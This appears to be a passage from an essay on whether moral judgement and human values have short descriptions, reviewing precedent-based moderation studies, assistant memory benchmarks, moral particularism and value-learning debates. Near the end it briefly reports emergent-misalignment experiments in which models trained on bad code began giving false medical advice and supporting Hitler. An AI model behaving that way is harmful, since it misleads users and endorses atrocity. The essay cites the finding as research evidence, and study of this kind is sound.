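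An interpreter can learn from principles which features count, and from cases where a principle stops applying. Caputo recommends that people respond both to proposed rules and to examples of how they apply, so that a model learns which features of a case matter. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes a similar proposal for "AI case law" and adds that people could challenge a decision by arguing that the cited case was different or that the earlier verdict was wrong.

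The analogy to courts has limits. A court publishes its reasons, and a higher court can overturn its decision, but a language model may cite a precedent that had no effect on its verdict.

### Testing precedents against rules

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past cases help more than written rules. The two tasks were to predict whether moderators had kept or removed comments in three Reddit communities, and to predict how toxic two groups of people would find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5.

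In the rules condition, a person or a language model read the community's guidelines, or the instructions for rating toxicity, and gave a verdict. In the cases condition, a program found the 15 most similar past cases. The person or model marked each as a precedent or not applicable, and the program derived the verdict from the precedents. The table gives the gain in accuracy from using cases, in percentage points.

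| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| toxicity, raters who had seen but not received abuse | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| toxicity, raters who had also received it | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains in the first four rows are statistically significant, but those in the last row are not. Chen and Zhang suggest that moderators in the last community were lenient even about doubtful comments, which left less for precedents to clarify.

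The people in the study also gave their own verdicts after reviewing the cases. In the first four groups, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. The verdicts that the program derived from the precedents were significantly more accurate, and they relied on people only to judge how similar the cases were. It seems that people could tell which cases were alike but then gave too much weight to their own opinions. AmItheAsshole was again an exception, where people's own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on the rules.

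*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports a similar weakness in language models. A model received one example for each possible verdict, chosen from cases on which people agreed, but this barely improved its agreement with people in most tests. A large exception was judging the fluency of summaries, where one model's agreement rose from 4.5 to 35.6 per cent. The examples stayed the same for every new case, whereas Chen and Zhang's program looked up new ones each time.

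Precedents produced large gains, but their comparison with rules was uneven. The past cases came with verdicts from the same group whose decisions the judge had to predict, while the rules were existing guidelines that nobody had fitted to those verdicts. A fairer comparison would use principles built from the same cases, for example by the inverse method. The amount of text also differed. The language model read the rules in one request but considered the 15 cases in 15 separate requests, and the program had to store a tenth of the data set to find them.

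None of these studies compares principles, cases and a mixture of both at the same prompt length or with the same amount of training compute. A fair test would start from one set of judged cases, build three texts of equal length and give them to the same model. It would also count any cases stored outside the prompt, such as ALEC's memory of scored texts. The results support using relevant cases where written guidelines are vague, but without such a test they can't show which form makes better use of a given amount of memory.

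The answer could also depend on model size. In the partial-exposure test, larger language models relied more on rules when they read examples, so a set of cases may work almost like a principle for a larger model but more like a list of precedents for a smaller one.

### What an assistant remembers about its user

A personal assistant faces the same choice after each conversation. It can keep the conversation or a summary of what the user seems to like. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this with requests that leave something out, such as a flight booking that doesn't mention the class of seat. The assistant has to infer the missing detail from earlier sessions.

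The benchmark has 4,695 such requests at three levels of difficulty. The missing setting appears in the user's history several times for recall requests, once for induction requests and never for transfer requests. In a transfer request, for example, the user might have booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, and the assistant has to infer that the user would want an economy seat.

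Yoon and colleagues' own method, PREFINE, stores one written hypothesis about the user's preferences. After each session, a language model proposes a new version, and a second step checks it against everything the user has done so far. If the hypothesis fails, the model revises it, up to five times. The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100 when the request came with no other context.

| What the assistant uses | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
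|---|---|---|---|
| the full history | 53 | 48 | 21 |
| passages similar to the request | 32 | 39 | 17 |
| extracted facts (Mem0) | 38 | 45 | 20 |
| a structured profile (LangMem) | 48 | 51 | 22 |
| linked notes (A-MEM) | 61 | 58 | 20 |
| one checked hypothesis (PREFINE) | 82 | 76 | 40 |

The short hypothesis did better than the full history, so having more text didn't help here. Looking up similar passages did worst, which makes sense because the lookup compares topics. A request about flights isn't similar in topic to a conversation about restaurants, even when the same preference about price applies to both.

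Retrieving passages worked much better when the request included the opening of the current conversation. GPT-5's transfer score was then 63 with retrieved passages and 68 with the hypothesis, compared with 43 with the full history. The choice between raw records and summaries therefore mattered less when the assistant had this extra context.

The benchmark's design favours summaries. Yoon and colleagues built it around five preferences, such as low cost, that each apply across several services and stay the same over time. Sessions that supported a user's preference always outnumbered those that conflicted with it. Every user's preference could therefore be described briefly. The preferences of a user who likes cheap restaurants and expensive hotels would be harder to summarise, and the stored bookings might be a better guide to them.

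PREFINE also needs more memory to learn a user's preferences than to apply them. The assistant reads only the hypothesis when it fills a gap, but the checking step reads the whole history after every session. Yoon and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from this check rather than from the repeated rewriting. An assistant that deleted each conversation after summarising it could not run the check, so it would lose a way to notice that an early guess about the user was wrong.

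Some designs keep both forms. *PRIME* (2025) combines raw records of past interactions with a more general memory of the user's preferences, held either as text or in the model's parameters. It also tests adding a written profile to the raw records. Such an assistant can use the summary for most requests and consult the records when a request doesn't fit the summary.

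## Whether moral judgement has a short description

PREFINE could sum up each simulated user in one short hypothesis because the benchmark's designers built the users around simple preferences. Nobody designed people's moral judgements, so there may be no short function that matches them. Philosophers have long argued about a closely related question, whether principles are the best way to understand morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines generalists as those who think they are, and particularists as those who deny it.

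Somebody who calls moral judgement compressible might mean any of three things. Suppose Ann has given her verdict on 1,000 cases.

- Her judgement has a short exact description if a rule of, say, 200 bits reproduces all 1,000 verdicts.
- It has a short approximation if such a rule reproduces most of them, for example 950.
- It has a short description for an informed interpreter if a few words are enough for somebody who already knows a lot about her. "Do what Ann would approve of" has 28 characters, or 224 bits as plain text. A close friend could apply it to most cases, but a stranger couldn't apply it at all.

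### McDowell's argument against a moral code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules can capture a virtuous person's judgement. His argument has three premises:

1. A virtuous person's reliable judgement is a kind of knowledge. A kind person, for example, can tell when a situation calls for kindness.
2. If somebody could state this knowledge in general principles, every right judgement would follow from a principle and the facts of the case.
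3. Whatever principles a person writes down, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes that person as wrong, even though the person hasn't changed their mind.

Suppose a kind person's rule is to avoid upsetting people. Sometimes someone else's right to something matters most, and the kind person has to upset one person to respect it. McDowell sees no limit to the ways such considerations can combine, so he doubts anyone could rank them in advance.

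The argument depends mostly on the premise about mechanical application. McDowell supports it with Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and he thinks the alternative should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". Experience with rules makes the premise believable but doesn't prove it, because the codes people have written are all fairly short, and their failures don't rule out a longer one that works.

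Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. He notes that a computer might use a principle far too long for this. The Debian 4.0 operating system has over 200 million lines of code, which he estimates would fill about 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes. A moral code of that length would still be a code, though it would be no use to a person or to an agent with little memory. McDowell's argument is therefore best read as evidence against a short exact description. It does not rule out a short approximation, such as a generalisation that holds for the most part.

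One objection is that anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, even if they can't state it. McDowell replies with an example from Wittgenstein. A man learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. The numbers up to 1000 fit both his way of continuing and ours. McDowell concludes that even "add 2" works only because people share a sense of what is similar to what. The example shows that a short rule needs an interpreter who continues it in the expected way, but it doesn't show that moral judgement has no short rule, since the number series has one.

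### Reasons that change with context

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical particularism, based on the claim that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* describes two of his examples. Telling the truth is usually good, but it would be regrettable to tell a Gestapo agent the truth even about the time of day. Returning a borrowed item is usually good too, but not if the lender stole it.

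Dancy calls this view holism about reasons. Holism doesn't imply that morality has no principles, although particularists have argued that it does. The parity rule, labelling B, is a counterexample. Every feature counts for a figure in half of all contexts and against it in the other half, yet the rule takes only 3 bits in a language that includes oddness.

A more realistic example is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case of a funny remark. Humour is a reason to make the remark only if the audience will appreciate it. Offensiveness can cancel that reason, and a gloomy mood can strengthen it. If each condition is either 1 or 0, the strength of the reason could be

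$$R = \text{funny} \times \text{appreciated} \times (1 - \text{offensive}) \times (1 + \text{gloomy}).$$

A funny remark to a receptive audience then scores 1, or 2 if the mood is gloomy. An offensive remark scores 0. If offensiveness makes the humour count against the remark, we can replace $(1 - \text{offensive})$ with $(1 - 2 \times \text{offensive})$, which changes the score to −1. The formula stays short even though the value of humour depends on all three other features. The same form fits McDowell's idea that courage "silences" danger, because a factor of zero stops the danger from being any reason to run away.

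Context-dependence can still make a function long if many features interact in unrelated ways. Any score over 20 binary features can be written as a sum with one weight for each combination of features, which takes 1,048,576 weights. If only single features and pairs matter, 211 weights are enough, which take 1,688 bits at 8 bits each. Including groups of three raises this to 1,351 weights and 10,808 bits. These are upper limits on the description length, because a regular pattern of interactions can have a much shorter description. For example, parity, which is 1 when an odd number of features are present and 0 otherwise, uses almost all of the million weights in this form, but it can also be written as (1 − (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)…(1 − 2x₂₀))/2, where each xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is not.

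Particularists need a stronger premise than holism to rule out a short function. The philosopher Selim Berker calls it noncombinatorialism, the claim that no finite expression describes how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. Berker argues that particularists have to accept this premise but that it undermines their position. If reasons don't combine in any way we can express, it is hard to say what it means for one of them to count in favour of an act.

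Dancy answers the general point about holism by arguing that any principles compatible with it would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness were identical to pleasure without malice, the corresponding principle would be no accident, even though it lets the value of pleasure vary with context. The dispute matters to an agent that has to judge new cases, because an accidental regularity could summarise all the cases so far without giving the agent any reason to expect it to hold in the next one.

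According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, some particularists make the weaker claim that good moral judgement doesn't depend on moral principles, even if some exist. If they are right, moral judgement could still have a short exact description, but people wouldn't be using it.

### Learning a moral word from a few cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, emphasise how much moral judgements depend on descriptive information. They imagine somebody who judges an act wrong after learning that it breaks a promise, then right after learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again after learning that many more people died as a result.

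The verdict changes twice here, but no reason has to switch between counting for the act and counting against it. A weighted sum with −1 for a broken promise, +10 for each life saved and −10 for each life lost gives −1 for breaking the promise, 9 if doing so saves a life, and −41 if five people also die. Changes of verdict are therefore not in themselves evidence for holism.

The three philosophers use this dependence on descriptions to argue against particularism. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases, then apply it to new ones, and they largely understand each other. If right acts shared nothing that a description could capture, the cases people learned from would not help them judge new ones. They conclude that right acts must share a pattern, and that anyone who has learned the word must have grasped it.

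The argument is a strong one against the idea that moral verdicts have no pattern. If the verdicts on figures with 20 features were random, a learner would get about half of the unseen figures right, no matter how many others it had stored. People who reliably do better than that on new cases must be using some regularity. But the argument doesn't show that the regularity has a short description.

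Suppose cases fall into 1,000 clusters, and a coin flip for each cluster sets the verdict for every case in it. A learner whose similarity measure recognises the clusters can judge every new case correctly after seeing one judged case from each. A rule that reproduces the verdicts will typically need at least about 1,000 bits, even if the clusters are already built into its interpreter.

The number of lessons limits how much a learner can take from them. If a child hears 10,000 verdicts of "right" or "wrong" on a fixed series of cases, there are $2^{10,000}$ possible series of verdicts, so the verdicts can add at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, to what the child's brain already contains. Explanations, stories and the choice of cases can add more. The argument from learning therefore mainly supports the claim that moral judgement has a short description for an interpreter that already knows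 a lot, and gives little evidence of how long the description would be for a machine that started with nothing.

Particularists have replied along similar lines. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, denies that the similarities between the first cases must be ones only a generalist can accept. McDowell had already discussed how little teaching people receive. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and talks about why, without stating a universal principle, and the pupil goes on to new cases. McDowell thinks it would be at least as remarkable if the pupil had to guess a hidden formula from the same instances. He prefers to say that teaching changes which similarities the pupil notices. In the terms used here, the lessons adjust a similarity measure that people largely share.

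In a second argument, Jackson, Pettit and Smith reason that moral words apply to acts because of how the acts are, so the acts a word applies to must share a natural feature. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) concludes that this isn't a compelling reason to reject the view that moral concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the acts they apply to share no such feature. Both sides usually accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way. This guarantees a function from descriptions to verdicts, but the function might be an enormous list. Such a list would be too large for an agent with little memory to store, and philosophers generally don't count it as a principle because it explains nothing.

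The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge offer another generalist argument. They argue that people can judge well in unfamiliar situations only if a finite number of considerations matter and a finite number of other factors change the effects of those considerations in regular ways. Critics reply that this overestimates how well people judge, because their judgement may fail in completely new situations. If the critics are right, the pattern that people learn may cover only cases fairly close to the ones they know.

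### A network that classifies moral cases

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how a person could learn right and wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Paul Churchland also sees moral knowledge as a skill stored in a trained network. He argues that no living creature could search a huge number of rules for the relevant ones and apply them in real time.

In later simulations, Guarini trained a small network to classify acts of killing and allowing to die as permissible or impermissible. The network received each case one phrase at a time, with phrases for the actor, the act, the motive and the consequences. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training worked far better when the network gave a verdict after every phrase than when it answered only at the end, and some versions learned only with the intermediate verdicts. These resemble the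 changing verdicts on the broken promise.

The network developed its own similarity measure while learning to classify the cases, without being told which were alike. Permissible and impermissible cases separated clearly along the main direction of variation. This supports McDowell's suggestion that instruction in verdicts can change a learner's sense of similarity, but Guarini doesn't think it supports Dancy. He argues that we can usefully describe the network by contributory standards, under which a feature always counts in the same direction but with a strength that can vary. For example, killing may always count against an act, but self-defence may outweigh it.

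The network is a longer description of its verdicts than a plain list would be. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 memory units and one output. If each memory unit feeds every hidden unit, the network has 792 weights, which take 6,336 bits at 8 bits each, while a list of verdicts for all 326 cases takes 326 bits. Guarini couldn't train it reliably with fewer hidden units. The experiment shows one way to learn moral classifications without explicit rules, but its cases involve only two people, two kinds of act and a few motives and consequences, and Guarini chose the training verdicts.

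### Complexity and fragility

In AI research, the best-known argument against a short reward function comes from the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He claims that human values are complex, meaning that no short program specifies what people want. They include many separate things, such as friendship, fairness, curiosity and play, that don't follow from a single principle. He also claims that value is fragile, so leaving out one part can ruin the result. In his 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*, he imagines a mind with almost all human values but no dislike of boredom. It might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever.

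Fragility and complexity are separate properties of a function. Parity over 20 features is a short rule but a fragile one, because an agent that leaves out one feature gets exactly half of all figures wrong. If the agent instead wants figures with more than half of 19 features on, leaving out one feature matters only when the other 18 are evenly split. An agent that guesses in those cases is still right about 91 per cent of the time overall. A random table of a million verdicts is complex but not fragile, because one wrong entry affects only one case.

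Evidence that values have many parts therefore doesn't show that each part is essential. The boredom example supports fragility because the imagined mind searches for the best possible future instead of judging ordinary ones. An agent that didn't mind boredom might still agree with people on nearly every everyday choice, since few of the options involve repeating one experience forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes suggests that the accuracy an approximation needs depends on how the agent uses it.

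Yudkowsky's claim about complexity also allows for a short description if the interpreter is already informed. "A good life for people" is a short phrase, and a reader who knows about people will take boredom into account without being told to. His claim is that this knowledge has to be stored somewhere.

### What fits in a genome

The size of the human genome seems to limit how complex values can be. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, to store. Only a fraction of this can concern motivation, and any part of human values that people don't learn from their environment has to come from that fraction. A commenter on *The Big Picture of Alignment Talk Part 1* says the unlearned sources of human values are no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector, and asks whether the talk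 thereby contradicts the thesis that values are complex.

Moral judgement can be small enough to fit in a genome and still be too complex for a short description. If a rough face detector takes 10,000 bits, a hundred parts of that size take a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That is tiny compared with the genome, but it is more than 1,600 times the 600-bit budget discussed earlier and far too long to state as a few principles.

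Another reply is that the genome may specify how people learn values rather than the values themselves. An agent could start with a one-line instruction, "copy your neighbours' verdict on each type of case". If the neighbours have independent verdicts on 1,000 types of case, the agent learns 1,000 bits of values that were not in its instructions. The same instruction would give it different values if its neighbours had different verdicts.

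*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that people's values are mostly concepts they learn through language. On this view, the cortex stores these concepts as webs of association, and simpler reward signals help connect them to behaviour. The paper describes this account as speculative and probably wrong in many details. If it is broadly right, the genome limits only the starting point and the learning process.

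The reply doesn't remove the limit entirely. If people agree on some value however differently they grew up, their agreement has to come from the genome or from something all human environments have in common.

### A low-dimensional bottleneck

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the limits on evolution. It argues that evolution had to control motivation through a few narrow channels so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour in limited ways. If so, people's values would vary along only a few dimensions, and a machine could learn them from a manageable number of demonstrations.

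The post supports this with Abbeel and Ng's formula for how many demonstrations are enough to learn a weighted sum of k features. The first two rows of the table give the formula's results for an error ε of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure.

| Setting | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| error of 0.1, discount factor 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| error of 0.1, discount factor 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |
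| error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward | 12,000 | 2.1 million |

The post treats 20 billion demonstrations as hopeless and says that a low dimension reduces the number by a factor of about 200, which is close to the 177 the formula gives. But the post describes the error as a tolerance of 10 per cent, while ε in the formula is an absolute amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward can reach 100, so an error of 0.1 is only 0.1 per cent of that maximum. The last row shows the results for a real 10 per cent tolerance, and 2.1 million demonstrations no longer look hopeless. The formula is also a worst-case guarantee, so a learner may need far fewer demonstrations.

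The post also suggests that people's inconsistency is a sign of lossy compression. Inconsistency is weak evidence of compression, because compressed preferences can still be consistent. A shopper who shortens "firm and unbruised" to "firm" makes mistakes, but her choices never form a cycle. Cycles can't arise for any agent that gives each outcome one fixed score.

More direct evidence comes from language models. *Alignment is Localized*, which the post quotes, found that keeping only four directions of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training. A commenter adds experiments on "emergent misalignment", where models trained to write bad code also began to give false medical advice and support Hitler. One or a few directions inside the model often controlled this behaviour, which might mean that the model's idea of goodness is simple.

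Another commenter objects that a model probably also has one direction, or very few, for "elephant", yet no one could explain elephants to an alien with a single 16-bit number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already represents what elephants are, and the same is true of goodness. The first commenter accepts much of this and looks for the concept in the model's weights instead. Some of these models have 8 billion parameters, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit in 8 gigabytes, along with everything else the model has learned. The first commenter expects fewer than ten directions to explain most of the variation in people's judgements of how good different acts are.

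The objection seems right about description length. The number of dimensions is how many numbers distinguish one judgement from another once an interpreter can compute those numbers. It does not measure how much memory the computation takes. One participant in the discussion concedes in a reply that each dimension may have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

A further objection is that people's values might be somewhat simple even without narrow channels such as the genetic bottleneck, because any effective learner needs a preference for simple solutions. A short reward function in the brain also doesn't limit how long a description of a person's learned values must be, since those values also depend on a lifetime of experience. The same commenter grants that with unlimited computing power one could derive the values from very few bits, because simple physical laws generated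 both the experience and the reward function, but no real agent could use such a description.

The post proposes a test. If people's values have about ten dimensions, prediction accuracy should rise quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. That result would show that a learner with suitable features needs few comparisons, but not how long a description of those features would be.

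### What evidence bears on each claim

Nobody has proved or disproved that moral judgement has a short exact description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has come close to a definition of "morally right" in non-moral terms that most others accept. This is some evidence against a short description, but philosophers may have missed one. If utilitarians are right, "maximise happiness" is a short description, though an agent also needs ways to measure happiness and predict what its acts will lead to. The prospects are better in smaller areas. Guarini mentions a learning program that found a surveyable principle for a restricted part of medical ethics. An exact description also needs a single set of verdicts to reproduce, which someone who answers the same question differently on different days doesn't have.

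A short approximation is easier to test, because an experimenter can fix a rule's length and count how many new verdicts it predicts correctly. The principles that Clifford and colleagues extracted reproduced roughly 60 to 66 per cent of held-out choices between chatbot answers, but a language model or a voting procedure had to apply them. We therefore know little about how well a rule of a given length approximates people's moral verdicts. Even a rule that scored well on ordinary cases might fail when an agent searches for extreme ones, as Yudkowsky worries.

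The evidence is strongest for a short description that relies on an informed interpreter. Children learn moral words from limited teaching, and in Findeis and colleagues' test with reversed choices, a few sentences were enough for GPT-4o, though not for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The philosophers Mark Lance and Margaret Little offer rules that openly depend on such an interpreter, such as "lying is wrong under normal conditions". Conditions aren't normal when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, or in a game where deception is part of the fun, and the reader has to recognise this. McDowell similarly says that examples of virtue need an "and so on" that only a cooperative listener can follow.
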